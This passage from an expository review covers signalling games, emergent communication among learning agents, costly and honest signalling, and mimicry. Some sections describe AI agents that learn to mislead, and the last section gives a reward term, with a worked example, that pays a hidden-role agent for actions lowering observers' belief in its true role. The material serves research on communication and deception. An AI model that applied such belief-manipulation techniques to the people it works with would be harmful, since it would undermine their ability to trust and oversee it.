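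Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, dropped the all-knowing receiver and made both players Q-learners. Their main version has six states, 0.2 apart, with six messages and eleven possible actions. Neither agent can react to what the other did in earlier rounds, so neither can punish a lie. Condorelli and Furlan interpret the two learners as representing a large population whose members meet anonymously. They tried 101 levels of bias from 0 to 0.5 and ran 1,000 simulations at each.

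Every simulation settled, usually in under a million rounds, and most ended in an equilibrium. At the few levels of bias where play did not reach equilibrium, an agent could have gained at most about 0.00085 on average by changing its own strategy.

The messages carried less information as the bias grew. Above a bias of 0.3, where babbling is the only equilibrium, communication almost disappeared. Between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents settled on either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. At a bias of 0.12, for example, the most informative equilibrium gives state 0 its own message, pairs 0.2 with 0.4, and groups the top three states. As the bias rises, the sender's preference for the most informative equilibrium over the second weakens, and the agents switch to the second shortly before the first ceases to exist.

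When the bias was below 0.1, the agents did less well than they could have. The states are 0.2 apart, so with a bias that small a sender gains nothing by pretending to be in the next state, and full revelation is an equilibrium. But the agents reached it only when the bias was close to zero. By 0.05 they had already switched to the equilibrium that is best when the bias is above 0.1.

These agents settled on the kind of equilibrium that Calvano and colleagues prove unstable, probably because Condorelli and Furlan let exploration fade to zero. Once the sender stops trying a spare message, the receiver stops revising its response to it, and that response may be one that gives no sender a reason to use the message. In Calvano and colleagues' model, occasional random messages never stop, which keeps the response to a spare message at 0.5. With a bias of 0.12, a sender in state 0.4 wants a response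 of 0.52 but gets only 0.3 in the best equilibrium, so it would be tempted to send the spare message. Whether a language settles or keeps cycling can therefore depend on whether exploration fades out, which many experimenters would regard as a technical detail.

When exploration faded more slowly, Condorelli and Furlan's agents came closer to the best equilibrium, but Calvano and colleagues' sender did worse. This may be because slower fading gives a learning receiver more time to find its best responses, while a receiver that knows the sender's policy doesn't need that time.

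The main findings held for different numbers of states, messages and actions, and for different forms of the losses. When the sender had nine messages for six states, it learned to avoid the surplus ones. With only three messages, the agents tended to find the most informative equilibrium that three allow.

In one variation, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver sometimes ended up with less than it would have had by ignoring every message, and the sender with more. Under equilibrium theory, this should not happen, because a receiver can always ignore what it hears. Condorelli and Furlan write that the sender "seems able to manipulate the receiver" and that they have no convincing explanation. They suspect that the receiver had several equally good responses to some messages. If so, it could drift between them without doing worse, while the sender would prefer the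 higher ones. That would explain the sender's gain better than the receiver's loss, so the case deserves closer study.

### Negotiators who had nothing to say

Earlier neural-network experiments had pointed to a much more pessimistic conclusion. In most of the early work that Lazaridou and Baroni survey, the agents shared a single reward, so a sender had nothing to gain by misleading. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues gave the agents separate rewards in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018). Two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each privately valued each type of item at between 0 and 10. They took turns proposing a division until one accepted the other's latest proposal. If neither accepted within a limit set at random between four and ten turns, both got nothing.

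The agents could have two channels. The first showed each agent's proposals to the other, and a proposal was binding if accepted. The second carried strings of arbitrary symbols, which agents could send without losing reward or committing to anything. When only the symbol channel was open, the proposals still determined how the items were divided, but the other agent had to accept or refuse them unseen. Cao and colleagues trained selfish agents, which each earned the value of their own items, and prosocial agents, which each earned the total value of both agents' items. The table shows the agents' joint reward as a share of the maximum, averaged over 20 training runs.

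| Agents | No communication | Free messages only | Free messages and visible proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents made no use of free messages and mostly repeated a single symbol. Each tried to take the whole pool, and which one succeeded appeared random. When they could see proposals, they compromised, and each received more than half of what the pool was worth to it.

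Prosocial agents did use the free channel. Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to guess the agents' private values from the messages, a task where chance accuracy was 20%. For prosocial pairs, it guessed 81% of the second agent's values correctly but only 26% of the first agent's, so the second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener. For selfish pairs, the figures were 25% and 21%.

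Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge, and saw it as agreeing with Crawford and Sobel. But Crawford and Sobel's model predicts that communication fails only beyond a certain degree of conflict, and this experiment tested only complete selfishness and complete sharing.

The game itself also gave selfish agents little reason to communicate. If the other agent must accept a proposal without seeing it, a selfish agent does best to ask for everything, whatever the other's values are. Learning those values wouldn't change its proposal, so the other agent gains nothing by revealing them. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) mentions a similar case, where the sender wants the same response whatever it knows, among the games that have only babbling equilibria. A negotiator that always wants the other side to give way is in nearly the same position.

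In another experiment, one agent trained with a community of ten partners, some selfish and some prosocial. A selfish agent that could see which partner it faced took 95% to 100% of the available value from the prosocial ones, and did not need language to do so. Without that information, and with only the proposal channel open, it took 76% to 88%.

### Varying the conflict by degrees

In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) challenged this pessimistic conclusion by varying the conflict in steps. They moved Crawford and Sobel's game onto a circle, so that the sender's and receiver's targets are a fixed angle apart. The players' interests match completely at 0° and are opposed at 180°. Neural networks trained by standard reinforcement learning communicated even when their interests partly conflicted, though less as the conflict grew.

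If each player's loss is the angle between the receiver's action and that player's target, a receiver that guesses costs either player 90° on average. A receiver that knows the state and aims at its own target misses the sender's target by the full bias, which is the angle between the two targets. The sender therefore prefers a guessing receiver to a fully informed one when the bias exceeds 90°. There is still something to gain from partial honesty, since at a bias of 120° an action midway between the targets would be only 60° from each.

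Nobody has worked out the equilibria on the circle, which makes it harder to use as a test of theory and is partly why Condorelli and Furlan returned to the line. On a line, each range in an equilibrium must be 4b longer than the one below it. Ranges can't keep growing all the way round a circle, so equilibria of this kind don't exist there for any bias above zero. The networks may have been communicating through a code that kept shifting, much as Calvano and colleagues' sender does.

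Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication from manipulation. When players share interests, a message that changes the receiver's action normally helps both. When their interests conflict, a sender can shift the receiver's action in its own favour and leave the receiver worse off than if it had ignored the message. Lowe and colleagues' proposed causal tests of listening would count both cases as successful communication. An experimenter studying agents with conflicting interests therefore has to record each player's payoff separately and compare it with what that player would get under babbling. This comparison revealed Condorelli and Furlan's odd result.

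Noukhovitch and colleagues then went back to the negotiation game. They concluded that communication emerges there only if both agents benefit from it, and they got competitive agents to communicate by slightly changing the rules.

### Reading a silent result

Cao and colleagues also suggested that their agents failed to communicate because they had no memory of earlier games and so couldn't punish a partner whose words and proposals didn't match. Memory may well help, but it isn't necessary. In later experiments, Condorelli and Furlan's agents had none and still exchanged information at biases up to 0.3.

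Training can also fail when the agents have no conflict of interest. Prosocial negotiators did worse with both channels open (0.92) than with free messages alone (0.99), although they could have ignored the extra channel. Cao and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in optimisation, saying that the ready-made meaning of the proposals led the agents into a habit they didn't leave. A similar training failure might stop selfish agents from communicating, and the experimenter would see the same repeated symbol as if conflicting interests were the cause.

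Agents that begin with a language avoid part of this problem. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), free conversation between language models raised their joint efficiency under competition from 18.0% to 63.2%.

For agents that start without a language, two checks can separate the explanations. The experimenter can tell the receiver the true state and see whether it acts differently, and whether that change would ever benefit the sender. The experimenter can also train the same networks with the bias b set to zero. If they still don't develop a code, their silence at a higher bias is not evidence about the effect of conflict.

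A third check is to compare the result with the best equilibrium, but how hard that is to find depends on the game. With evenly spread states and squared losses, it takes a few lines of arithmetic. In cheap-talk games generally, even approximating the best equilibrium to within a certain margin is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. An experimenter who invents a richer game may be unable to tell whether its agents communicated as much as their interests allowed.

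## Putting a price on signals and testing whether it keeps them honest

When sending signals carries no penalty, a sender whose interests conflict enough with the receiver's can't signal anything credible. An experimenter can try to restore honesty by subtracting from the sender's reward each time it sends a signal. Biologists have argued for fifty years about why this might work. The answer matters to a designer because it determines whether honest senders must lose reward, or only those tempted to lie.

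### Must an honest signal be costly?

Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) recount in *A general signalling theory* how Zahavi broadened his claim about the peacock's tail after his 1975 article. By 1997, in a book with Avishag Zahavi, he applied it to all communication: "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". The cost also had to be wasteful, since an animal that can waste something must have plenty of it. This view, called the *handicap principle*, entered the textbooks after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. Males in the model choose how much to advertise, and advertising lowers survival more for males in poor condition. Honest advertising was stable in the model, and Grafen took this as confirmation of Zahavi's idea.

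Számadó and colleagues think Grafen misread his own model, in which a male's fitness is his mating success multiplied by his chance of survival. Suppose a longer tail raises a male's expected matings from 2 to 2.5. If it cuts a strong male's chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.7, his fitness rises from 1.6 to 1.75. If it cuts a weak male's chance from 0.5 to 0.3, his fitness falls from 1 to 0.75, so he keeps his tail short. The strong male's longer tail is an investment rather than a waste, because the extra matings outweigh the lower chance of survival.

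On this account, honesty depends on a *trade-off*, in which an animal can get more of one thing only by giving up some of another, and strong animals must get better terms than weak ones. Számadó and colleagues want to drop the phrase "costly signalling" along with the handicap. Their objection is partly about terminology, since they accept that the models need marginal costs (the extra cost of signalling a little more), and an economist used to the single-crossing condition would find little to dispute. Their substantive point is that the cost honest senders incur is separate from whatever keeps them honest.

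Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, had already proved that signals can be honest without being costly. In their simplest example, a signaller can claim any quality up to its true one at no cost, but dies if it claims more, so everyone tells the truth and no one bears a cost. The cost can also rise smoothly, and honest signals can still cost as little as one likes, provided it rises steeply just beyond the truth. But the cost has to depend on the signaller's quality in the right way, and often it can't. If begging is dangerous because the noise attracts predators, a hungry chick and a full one run the same risk, and Lachmann and colleagues agree that honest begging would then be costly.

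Field measurements have often fit poorly with the handicap principle. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* cites findings that begging calls cost far less than biologists often assume, and that peacocks with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones. The second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because a stronger male might take off faster despite his train. These studies also measure the costs that honest animals incur, whereas in theory honesty depends on the costs a cheat would incur. Lachmann and colleagues recommend measuring the cost of departing from the honest signal. This is hard to do with a peacock but easy with a trained agent, because the experimenter can force the agent to send another type's signal.

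Számadó and colleagues describe an experiment that would distinguish the handicap principle from their own theory. It varies whether signalling is rewarded, free or costly, and separately whether the trade-off is absent, the same for everyone or more favourable to high-quality senders. The handicap principle predicts honesty wherever signals are costly, while their theory predicts it wherever the trade-off favours high-quality senders. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment with human players that supported the trade-off theory.

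### The Sir Philip Sidney game

John Maynard Smith devised the Sir Philip Sidney game in 1991 to put the handicap principle in its simplest form. He named it after the Elizabethan poet who, lying wounded on a battlefield, is supposed to have given his water to another wounded soldier. The sender, called the *beneficiary*, may or may not be thirsty and can signal at a cost c. The receiver, called the *donor*, is a relative who has the water and sees only whether the beneficiary signals.

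A beneficiary that gets the water survives for certain. Without it, a thirsty beneficiary dies, and one that isn't thirsty survives with probability V. The donor survives for certain if it keeps the water, and with probability U if it gives the water away. Each player tries to maximise its *inclusive fitness*, which is its own survival plus r times the other's, where r measures how closely they are related. With artificial agents, an experimenter creates the same incentives by adding a fraction r of each agent's reward to the other's.

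Take U = 0.8, V = 0.6 and r = 0.4. Giving lowers the donor's chance of survival by 0.2. Saving a thirsty relative is worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 to the donor, and helping one that isn't thirsty is worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The donor therefore wants to give only to thirsty relatives.

The beneficiary also has a stake in the donor's survival, so taking the water lowers its own payoff by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. After this loss, a thirsty beneficiary still gains 0.92 and one that isn't thirsty gains 0.32. Their interests conflict when the beneficiary isn't thirsty, because it still wants the water and the donor would rather keep it. If the donor gives only in response to a signal, thirsty beneficiaries will signal as long as c is at most 0.92, and the others will stay silent as long as c is at least 0.32. Honest signalling is therefore an equilibrium for any c from 0.32 to 0.92.

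In general, an honest equilibrium has to satisfy two conditions. The donor must want to give to the thirsty and to nobody else:

r > 1 − U > r(1 − V).

The price must also lie between what the water is worth to each type of beneficiary:

(1 − V) − r(1 − U) ≤ c ≤ 1 − r(1 − U).

Signalling has the same cost for thirsty and non-thirsty beneficiaries in this game, so honesty is stable only if the thirsty also bear a cost of at least 0.32, as Zahavi would expect. They bear it only because the game gives both types the same cost. Honesty would be just as stable if signalling cost 0.32 for beneficiaries that were not thirsty and nothing for those that were.

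The upper limit of 0.92 assumes that the program subtracts c whatever the donor does. Some versions instead multiply the beneficiary's survival by 1 − c, so a thirsty beneficiary that signals in vain loses nothing, because it was going to die anyway. The donor compares 0.8 + 0.4(1 − c) for giving with 1 for keeping, and gives only if c is below 0.5. At c = 0.75, a signal would be honest but useless, because it would lower the sender's survival too much for the donor to benefit from giving.

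### Honest signalling can leave both players worse off

Even a stable, honest signal may not be worth its cost. Bergstrom and Lachmann's *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?* compared the honest equilibrium of this game with the equilibria in which nobody signals. The table compares them using the numbers above, assuming the beneficiary is equally likely to be thirsty or not.

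| Outcome | Beneficiary's inclusive fitness | Donor's inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Honest signalling at c = 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.156 |
| No signals, donor always gives | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| No signals, donor never gives (not an equilibrium at these odds) | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| Honest signalling if the thirsty paid nothing | 1.16 | 1.22 |

In the first row, a thirsty beneficiary gets 0.68 from its own survival and 0.32 from its share in the donor's, and one that isn't thirsty gets 0.6 and 0.4, so each type gets 1.00 in total. The donor gets 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.68 = 1.072 when the beneficiary is thirsty and 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.24 when it isn't. If the donor always gave without being asked, the beneficiary would get 1 + 0.32 = 1.32 and the donor 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.20, so both would be better off on average.

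The donor loses because it gains less from the information than it loses through its relative's signals. Knowing who is thirsty saves the donor 0.04 in half of all encounters, or 0.02 on average, but its share of what its relative loses by signalling averages 0.064.

Bergstrom and Lachmann point out that the lowest price that keeps signals honest doesn't depend on how common thirst is, although the value of the information does. With these numbers, a donor that learns nothing gives if the probability of thirst is above 1/6 and keeps the water otherwise. If the probability is 1/10 and there are no signals, the donor now keeps the water and thirsty beneficiaries die. The beneficiary then averages 0.94 and the donor 1.216. Honest signalling at a price of 0.32 raises these to 1.00 and 1.223. An experimenter who sets the probability of thirst therefore also determines whether the agents can gain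 from honest signalling.

The problem also arises when need varies continuously. In a version by Rufus Johnstone and Grafen, each player's probability of surviving without the resource varies randomly between 0 and 1, and signals can have any strength. Bergstrom and Lachmann calculate that both players do worse with signalling than with guesswork whenever r is below about 0.816, which includes full siblings at 0.5. Siblings would average 1.08 as beneficiaries and 1.26 as donors with signalling, compared with 1.11 and 1.28 without it.

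Bergstrom and Lachmann's later article, *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, showed that honest signals between relatives can be free in this game under very general conditions, and that all players then do better than under the alternatives studied earlier. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, the free signals distinguish only broad ranges of need. In this game, the beneficiary has a further reason not to exaggerate, because the lie would hurt a relative whose survival it values.

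### What the Q-learners learned

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi had pairs of Q-learners play the Sir Philip Sidney game for 500 rounds, with 1,000 runs for each setting. The beneficiary could stay silent, send a weak signal at a cost of 0.25, or send a strong one at a cost of 0.75. Both agents acted at random for the first 50 rounds, then gradually explored less. The table gives the results for a learning rate of 0.9, which means each new payoff almost replaces the old estimate, and a discount rate of 0.1, which means later rounds hardly count. Agents learned the predicted strategies most often with this combination.

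| r | V | U | Predicted outcome | Runs in which the beneficiary learned never to signal | Runs in which the donor learned the predicted act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No signal, donor keeps | 83.3% | 97.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | No signal, donor gives | 46.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.95 | No signal, donor gives | 82.4% | 48.2% |

In every setting, the predicted strategy was the most common one for each player, though not always in a majority of runs. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game gives agents no incentive to signal honestly.

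The three settings cannot support so broad a conclusion, because an honest equilibrium requires a donor that wants to give only to the thirsty, and none of them has such a donor.

| Setting (r, V, U) | Cost to the donor of giving | Value to it of saving a thirsty relative | Value to it of helping one that isn't thirsty | Whom it wants to give to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Nobody |
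| 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.72 | Everybody |
| 0.9, 0.75, 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.225 | Everybody |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 (the worked example) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | The thirsty only |

No price could have made honest signalling an equilibrium in these runs, because a donor that wants to treat everyone alike has no use for a signal.

The signal also had nothing to reveal, because Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi ran each setting with a beneficiary that was always thirsty and again with one that never was. Their reason was that Maynard Smith had shown the probability of thirst to be irrelevant. That probability does drop out of the conditions for an honest equilibrium, but only if the beneficiary can be either thirsty or not.

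To argue that a beneficiary never gains by signalling, they compare its payoffs with and without a signal while holding the donor's act fixed. A signal can only lower the beneficiary's payoff in that comparison, but a signal is meant to change what the donor does. By the same reasoning, nobody in Spence's job market would buy education, since education only costs money if the wage is fixed.

It is also unclear whether the donor could see the current signal. The paper describes a donor that observes the signal before acting, but it defines the state on which each agent bases its choice as both players' moves in the previous round. That definition gives the six states the paper reports for the donor. If the program follows that definition, the donor couldn't respond to the current signal.

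The study does show that Q-learners can arrive at unprompted giving without the experimenter listing it among the permitted strategies. In the second setting, the donor learned to give unconditionally in almost 95% of runs. Yet in more than half of the runs the beneficiary did not learn to stay silent permanently, although each signal cost it at least 0.25 and gained it nothing. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that the beneficiary's estimated values for silence and for a weak signal stayed close together, and they suggest that longer exploration would separate them. The signals meant nothing, but an observer who saw only the signals might have taken them for requests.

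It is still unknown whether such learners can discover honest signalling. A fair test could use the worked example, with the beneficiary's thirst drawn afresh each round and the current signal shown to the donor. Neither of the study's two signal costs would work. At 0.25, a beneficiary that wasn't thirsty would signal too, and at 0.75, with the cost multiplied as it is in the study, the donor wouldn't respond. At 0.4, the honest equilibrium is strict, because a beneficiary that isn't thirsty would lose 0.08 by signalling and the donor would lose 0.04 by misjudging either case. Those margins are small, so learning may be slow. The probability of thirst should also be below 1/6, because otherwise unconditional giving suits both agents and they might settle on it.

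### Whether honesty evolves

Simulations of evolution come closer to such a test, because they include games with an honest equilibrium. In *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, Huttegger and Zollman report results for the replicator dynamics when parent and child have partly conflicting interests. Honest signalling was the only strict equilibrium, but populations were more likely to end up without signals. In some cases, fewer than 20% of random starting populations evolved honest signalling. They conclude that biologists had explained why honesty would last once it existed, but in a way that made it hard to explain how it began.

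The worked example suggests one reason. Suppose that some donors give in response to a signal and the rest never give. Signalling costs a thirsty beneficiary c and gains it 0.92 if the donor responds, so it is worthwhile only if the share of responsive donors is above c/0.92. That threshold is 35% at the lowest price that keeps signals honest and 98% at a price of 0.9. Donors gain nothing by being responsive until thirsty beneficiaries signal. A price that deters liars more safely therefore also makes it harder for honest signalling to start.

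In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) found the same pattern more generally. They drew 1,000 random versions of the game in which honest signalling was an equilibrium, and started each from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting populations led to honesty. Honesty evolved more often where signalling reduced the sender's payoff less. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report that Catteeuw, Manderick and Han found honest signalling to be less common in finite populations than in the infinite ones that most models assume, and less stable the smaller the population.

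Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi object that simulations of this kind only select among strategies the modeller listed beforehand. The objection has little force against Kane and Zollman, who gave each player four strategies. With two types, two signals and two acts, those four are the only fixed rules possible for players who can't remember earlier rounds.

### Below the honest price

Communication can survive even if the price is too low to deter liars. When thirst is rare enough that an uninformed donor would keep the water, the game has a semi-separating equilibrium, which biologists call a *hybrid equilibrium*. Thirsty beneficiaries always signal, some of the others imitate them, and donors respond to only some of the signals. Kane and Zollman credit Elliott Wagner, and Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger, with showing that such equilibria occur in many signalling games with partly conflicting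 interests.

Suppose that in the worked example a beneficiary has a 1/10 chance of being thirsty and a signal costs 0.2. A donor will mix between giving and keeping the water only if both are equally good, which happens when one signaller in six is thirsty. Each thirsty beneficiary must therefore be matched by five imitators. There are nine non-thirsty beneficiaries for every thirsty one, so 5/9 of them signal. Non-thirsty beneficiaries will mix between signalling and staying silent only if the expected value of the water they get by signalling equals the signal's cost. Water is worth 0.32 to them, so donors must respond to 0.2/0.32 = 62.5% of signals.

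| Price of a signal | Share of non-thirsty beneficiaries that signal | Share of signals that donors respond to | Thirsty beneficiary's inclusive fitness | Donor's average inclusive fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% | 0.92 | 1.220 |
| 0.32 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.223 |
| 0.2 | 5/9 | 62.5% | 0.78 | 1.168 |
| 0.1 | 5/9 | 31% | 0.59 | 1.192 |
| 0 | Any | 0 | 0.40 | 1.216 |

Thirsty beneficiaries do best when a signal costs exactly 0.32. Each reduction below that leaves them worse off, because they lose more from donors becoming less responsive than they gain from the lower signal cost. Lowering the cost of a signal can also raise the average cost of signalling per encounter, because more beneficiaries signal. When the cost falls from 0.32 to 0.2, the share who signal rises from one in ten to six in ten, and the average cost per encounter rises from 0.032 to 0.12.

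Within this range, the price changes the donors' response rate but not the rate of imitation, which gives an experimenter a way to recognise the equilibrium. If the price falls from 0.2 to 0.1, imitation should stay at 5/9 while the donors' response rate halves. Honest agents that made mistakes would not be expected to show this pattern. Measurements should be averaged over a long stretch of training, because the shares of imitators and responsive donors can circle around the equilibrium, as strategies did in the reputation game.

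Kane and Zollman tested which kind of signalling evolves when both fully and partly honest signalling are possible. They gave the child two signals, one with a high enough cost to keep it honest and one without, and again drew 1,000 random games. In the vast majority, populations were more likely to reach the partly honest equilibrium than the fully honest one. The exceptions were games where the higher-cost signal cost very little and the other almost nothing. The sampled games all assumed that parents would withhold the resource if they knew nothing, and randomly drawn parameters give little indication of how often such conditions occur in nature. The simulations also left out mutation and chance. Still, the results are evidence against expecting full honesty by default just because some signal cost could sustain it. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes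 an experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which human players with conflicting interests also developed partly informative communication.

### When imitation becomes cheap for everyone

The lower rows of the table describe what happens when an invention makes a trusted signal easier for everyone to produce. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, argue that AI is doing this to signals that used to require mental effort. A thoughtful apology shows that the writer cared enough to spend time on it. It also shows that the writer understands what went wrong, because that understanding is hard to fake without thinking the matter through. If a chatbot can produce the same text from a one-line prompt, the text is no longer good evidence of care or understanding.

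How much is lost depends on whose effort AI reduces. Suppose that a good application letter takes an able applicant 0.55 units of effort and a less able one 1.1. If the job is worth between those two amounts, only the able applicant will write one. If AI reduces the less able applicant's effort to the able one's, the letter can't separate them at all. If AI halves both, to 0.275 and 0.55, the letter still separates them, but only for jobs worth between those new amounts. For a job worth 1, everyone now writes a good letter. Wojtowicz and DeDeo make the same distinction, and note that even in the second case the signal can support only smaller benefits than before. An employer could restore the original range by asking for twice as much writing, but this stops working once writing takes almost no effort.

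In experiments by Glikson and Asscher (2023), people judged an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, if the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling or grammar had no such effect. This fits the theory that readers value the effort behind an apology. The theory also predicts that apologies written without any help should lose credibility too when readers can't tell the difference, but these experiments didn't test that.

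The damage from losing an informative signal depends on what receivers do without it. In the Sir Philip Sidney game, if the recipient is as likely to be thirsty as not, the donor gives anyway, and both players are better off without the signal. If the chance of thirst is one in ten, the donor keeps the water and the thirsty die. Employers who would have interviewed most applicants anyway lose little when letters stop being informative, but an able applicant they would otherwise reject loses the only way to stand out. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the harm to fall mostly on people outside trusted networks and formal institutions, who have no reputation to rely on instead.

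The same threat arises more slowly in animal signalling. Lachmann and colleagues point out that if honesty depends on the cost of producing a signal, natural selection favours any signaller that can produce it at lower cost, and a series of such reductions could destroy the system. They expect honesty to last longer when receivers punish false signals, because a sender can't reduce the punishment by making the signal easier to produce.

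## Giving agents hidden traits to conceal or imitate

In the Sir Philip Sidney game, a sender chooses from a short list of signals, and the designer sets how much each one reduces the sender's payoff. When agents move around, forage or produce text, anything that one type does differently can reveal its type, and an impostor loses whatever payoff it gives up to maintain its disguise. The designer controls that loss only indirectly, by deciding which agents have the hidden trait, what others can observe and how each agent is rewarded. The trait's frequency also matters, because a disguise works only if observers usually benefit from trusting it.

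### How many imitators a signal can bear

Some harmless animals copy the warning colours of a toxic species, so predators leave them alone. Biologists call this *Batesian mimicry* and call the toxic species the *model*. The predator is the receiver, which must decide whether to eat an animal with these colours.

Casey, Massey and Mishra (2020), in *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels*, give the predator 0.4 for leaving an animal alone, 0.1 for eating a toxic one and 1.2 for eating a harmless one. Prey get 1 if the predator leaves them alone and 0.1 if it eats them. If a share m of the animals with warning colours are mimics, the predator should avoid them all as long as

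1.2m + 0.1(1 − m) < 0.4,

so m must be below 3/11, or about 27%. Eighty toxic animals can therefore protect up to 30 mimics, each of which gains 0.9 from its disguise. With more mimics than that, the predator does better to eat every animal with the colours, and toxic and harmless prey both fall to 0.1.

The threshold depends on how bad it is for the predator to eat a toxic animal. If doing so yielded −2 instead of 0.1, the predator should avoid animals with the warning colours until mimics made up 75% of them. Mimics can therefore outnumber the toxic animals they imitate if those animals are harmful enough to eat.

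Displaying the colours has no drawback in this model, so every harmless animal gains by copying them as long as predators heed them. If harmless animals make up less than 3/11 of all prey, they can all copy the colours and predators will still avoid any animal that has them. If the two kinds are equally common, the colours no longer deter predators once more than three in eight harmless animals have them. No informative equilibrium can last in that case, because nothing stops the imitation before that point.

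Casey and colleagues simulated one population each of toxic prey, harmless prey and predators, in which the prey's markings and the predators' responses could both mutate. Toxic prey and predators settled on a warning signal, harmless prey copied it, and predators went back to eating everything. Then the cycle began again with another signal. Each population's size was fixed in these simulations, so imitation spread through changes in markings, not through growth in the number of harmless prey.

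### Two senders and an interrogator

Networks that produce strings of symbols can imitate in more ways than by copying one marking. In *Seq2Seq Mimic Games*, Leni, Levine and Quigley (2018) trained three such networks on a game inspired by Turing's imitation game. An interrogator may send a question to two senders, blue and red, and receives an anonymous message from each. It earns reward for identifying which sender wrote each message. Blue earns reward when the interrogator recognises its message, and red earns reward when the interrogator mistakes red's message for blue's.

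The symbols have no meaning at the start. After every round, all three agents learn who sent which message and what the interrogator guessed. This gives the interrogator correct labels to learn from and shows red exactly what blue has been sending.

Leni and colleagues varied the longest message each sender could produce and the number of hidden units in its network, which limits how complicated its behaviour can be. The interrogator always had eight hidden units.

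| Questions allowed | Blue: longest message, hidden units | Red: longest message, hidden units | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | Pooling |
| No | 6, 8 | 5, 8 | Separating |
| No | 5, 8 | 6, 8 | Pooling |
| Yes | 8, 8 | 8, 4 | Separating |
| Yes | 8, 4 | 8, 8 | Pooling |
| Yes | 8, 16 | 8, 8 | Pooling |
| Yes | 8, 8 | 8, 16 | Pooling |

When blue could send six symbols and red only five, blue learned that a six-symbol message identified it. Red couldn't send such a message, just as low-ability applicants can't obtain certain certificates. When red had the longer limit, it kept its messages short, because a sixth symbol would have revealed its identity. The agents had to discover these limits by trial and error.

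The separation in the fourth row came about differently. Leni and colleagues expected the interrogator to vary its questions to catch red out, but the interrogator and blue each settled on a fixed sequence, which should have been easy to copy. With only four hidden units, however, red could not keep its answers stable, because each round of training disturbed what it had already learned, and this instability exposed it. Blue had not found a signal too hard for red to copy, so a better training method for red might have removed the separation. Doubling blue's network to 16 units didn't help, since a red network with eight units could still copy it.

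The paper reports only the kind of outcome in each case, not the interrogator's accuracy or the number of runs, so it can't show how reliably these outcomes occur. The first three rows still match the theoretical prediction that an extra ability produces an honest signal only if the type that wants recognition has it.

### Paying an agent to mislead

In the mimic games, red disguises itself with a single message. In a richer environment, an impostor has to keep up its disguise over many actions while pursuing its own goal. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) built such an environment, Rescue the General, in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*. The main version has four blue soldiers, one red and one green. The blue soldiers know which direction the general is in and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. The red soldier must find the general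 and shoot him. The green soldier harvests trees and has no stake in what happens to the general.

| Event | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| General killed | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| General rescued | −10 | 0 | Enough to bring its total to 10 |
| Time runs out | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Green harvests a tree | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Blue also earns small rewards for reaching the general and moving him towards the edge.

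The soldiers can move and shoot but can't send messages, so others have to infer a soldier's team from what it does. Blue and green soldiers see five tiles in each direction and can't see who is on any team, even their own. Each soldier has an individual colour, so others can remember its past behaviour. The red soldier sees six tiles and can see the teams of the soldiers in view. If it wants to pass for green, it has to spend time near trees instead of searching for the general.

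Aitchison and colleagues gave some red soldiers an extra reward for misleading others, a method they call *Bayesian belief manipulation*. It relies on Bayes' rule. When a soldier takes action a, an observer's probability for the soldier's true role should change by the factor

ρ = π\*(a | h) / Σ π_z(a | h) P(z).

The numerator is the probability that a soldier with the true role would take that action in situation h. The denominator averages this probability over all roles z, weighted by how likely the observer thought each role was before seeing the action. The bonus is −log ρ, which is positive if the action makes the true role seem less likely and negative if it makes it seem more likely.

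Suppose that the observer is a blue soldier who knows only the team sizes, and so gives each other soldier a probability of 1/5 of being red, 1/5 of being green and 3/5 of being blue. For illustration, suppose also that a green soldier would walk to a nearby tree with probability 0.8, and a red or blue one with probability 0.1. If the red soldier walks to the tree, then ρ = 0.1/0.24 = 0.42. The observer's probability that the soldier is red falls from 20% to about 8%, and the red soldier receives a bonus of 0.88. Suppose instead that the action is firing a shot, which a red soldier would do with probability 0.5 and the others with probability 0.05. If the red soldier fires, the observer's probability that it is red rises to 71%, and the red soldier receives a penalty of 1.27.

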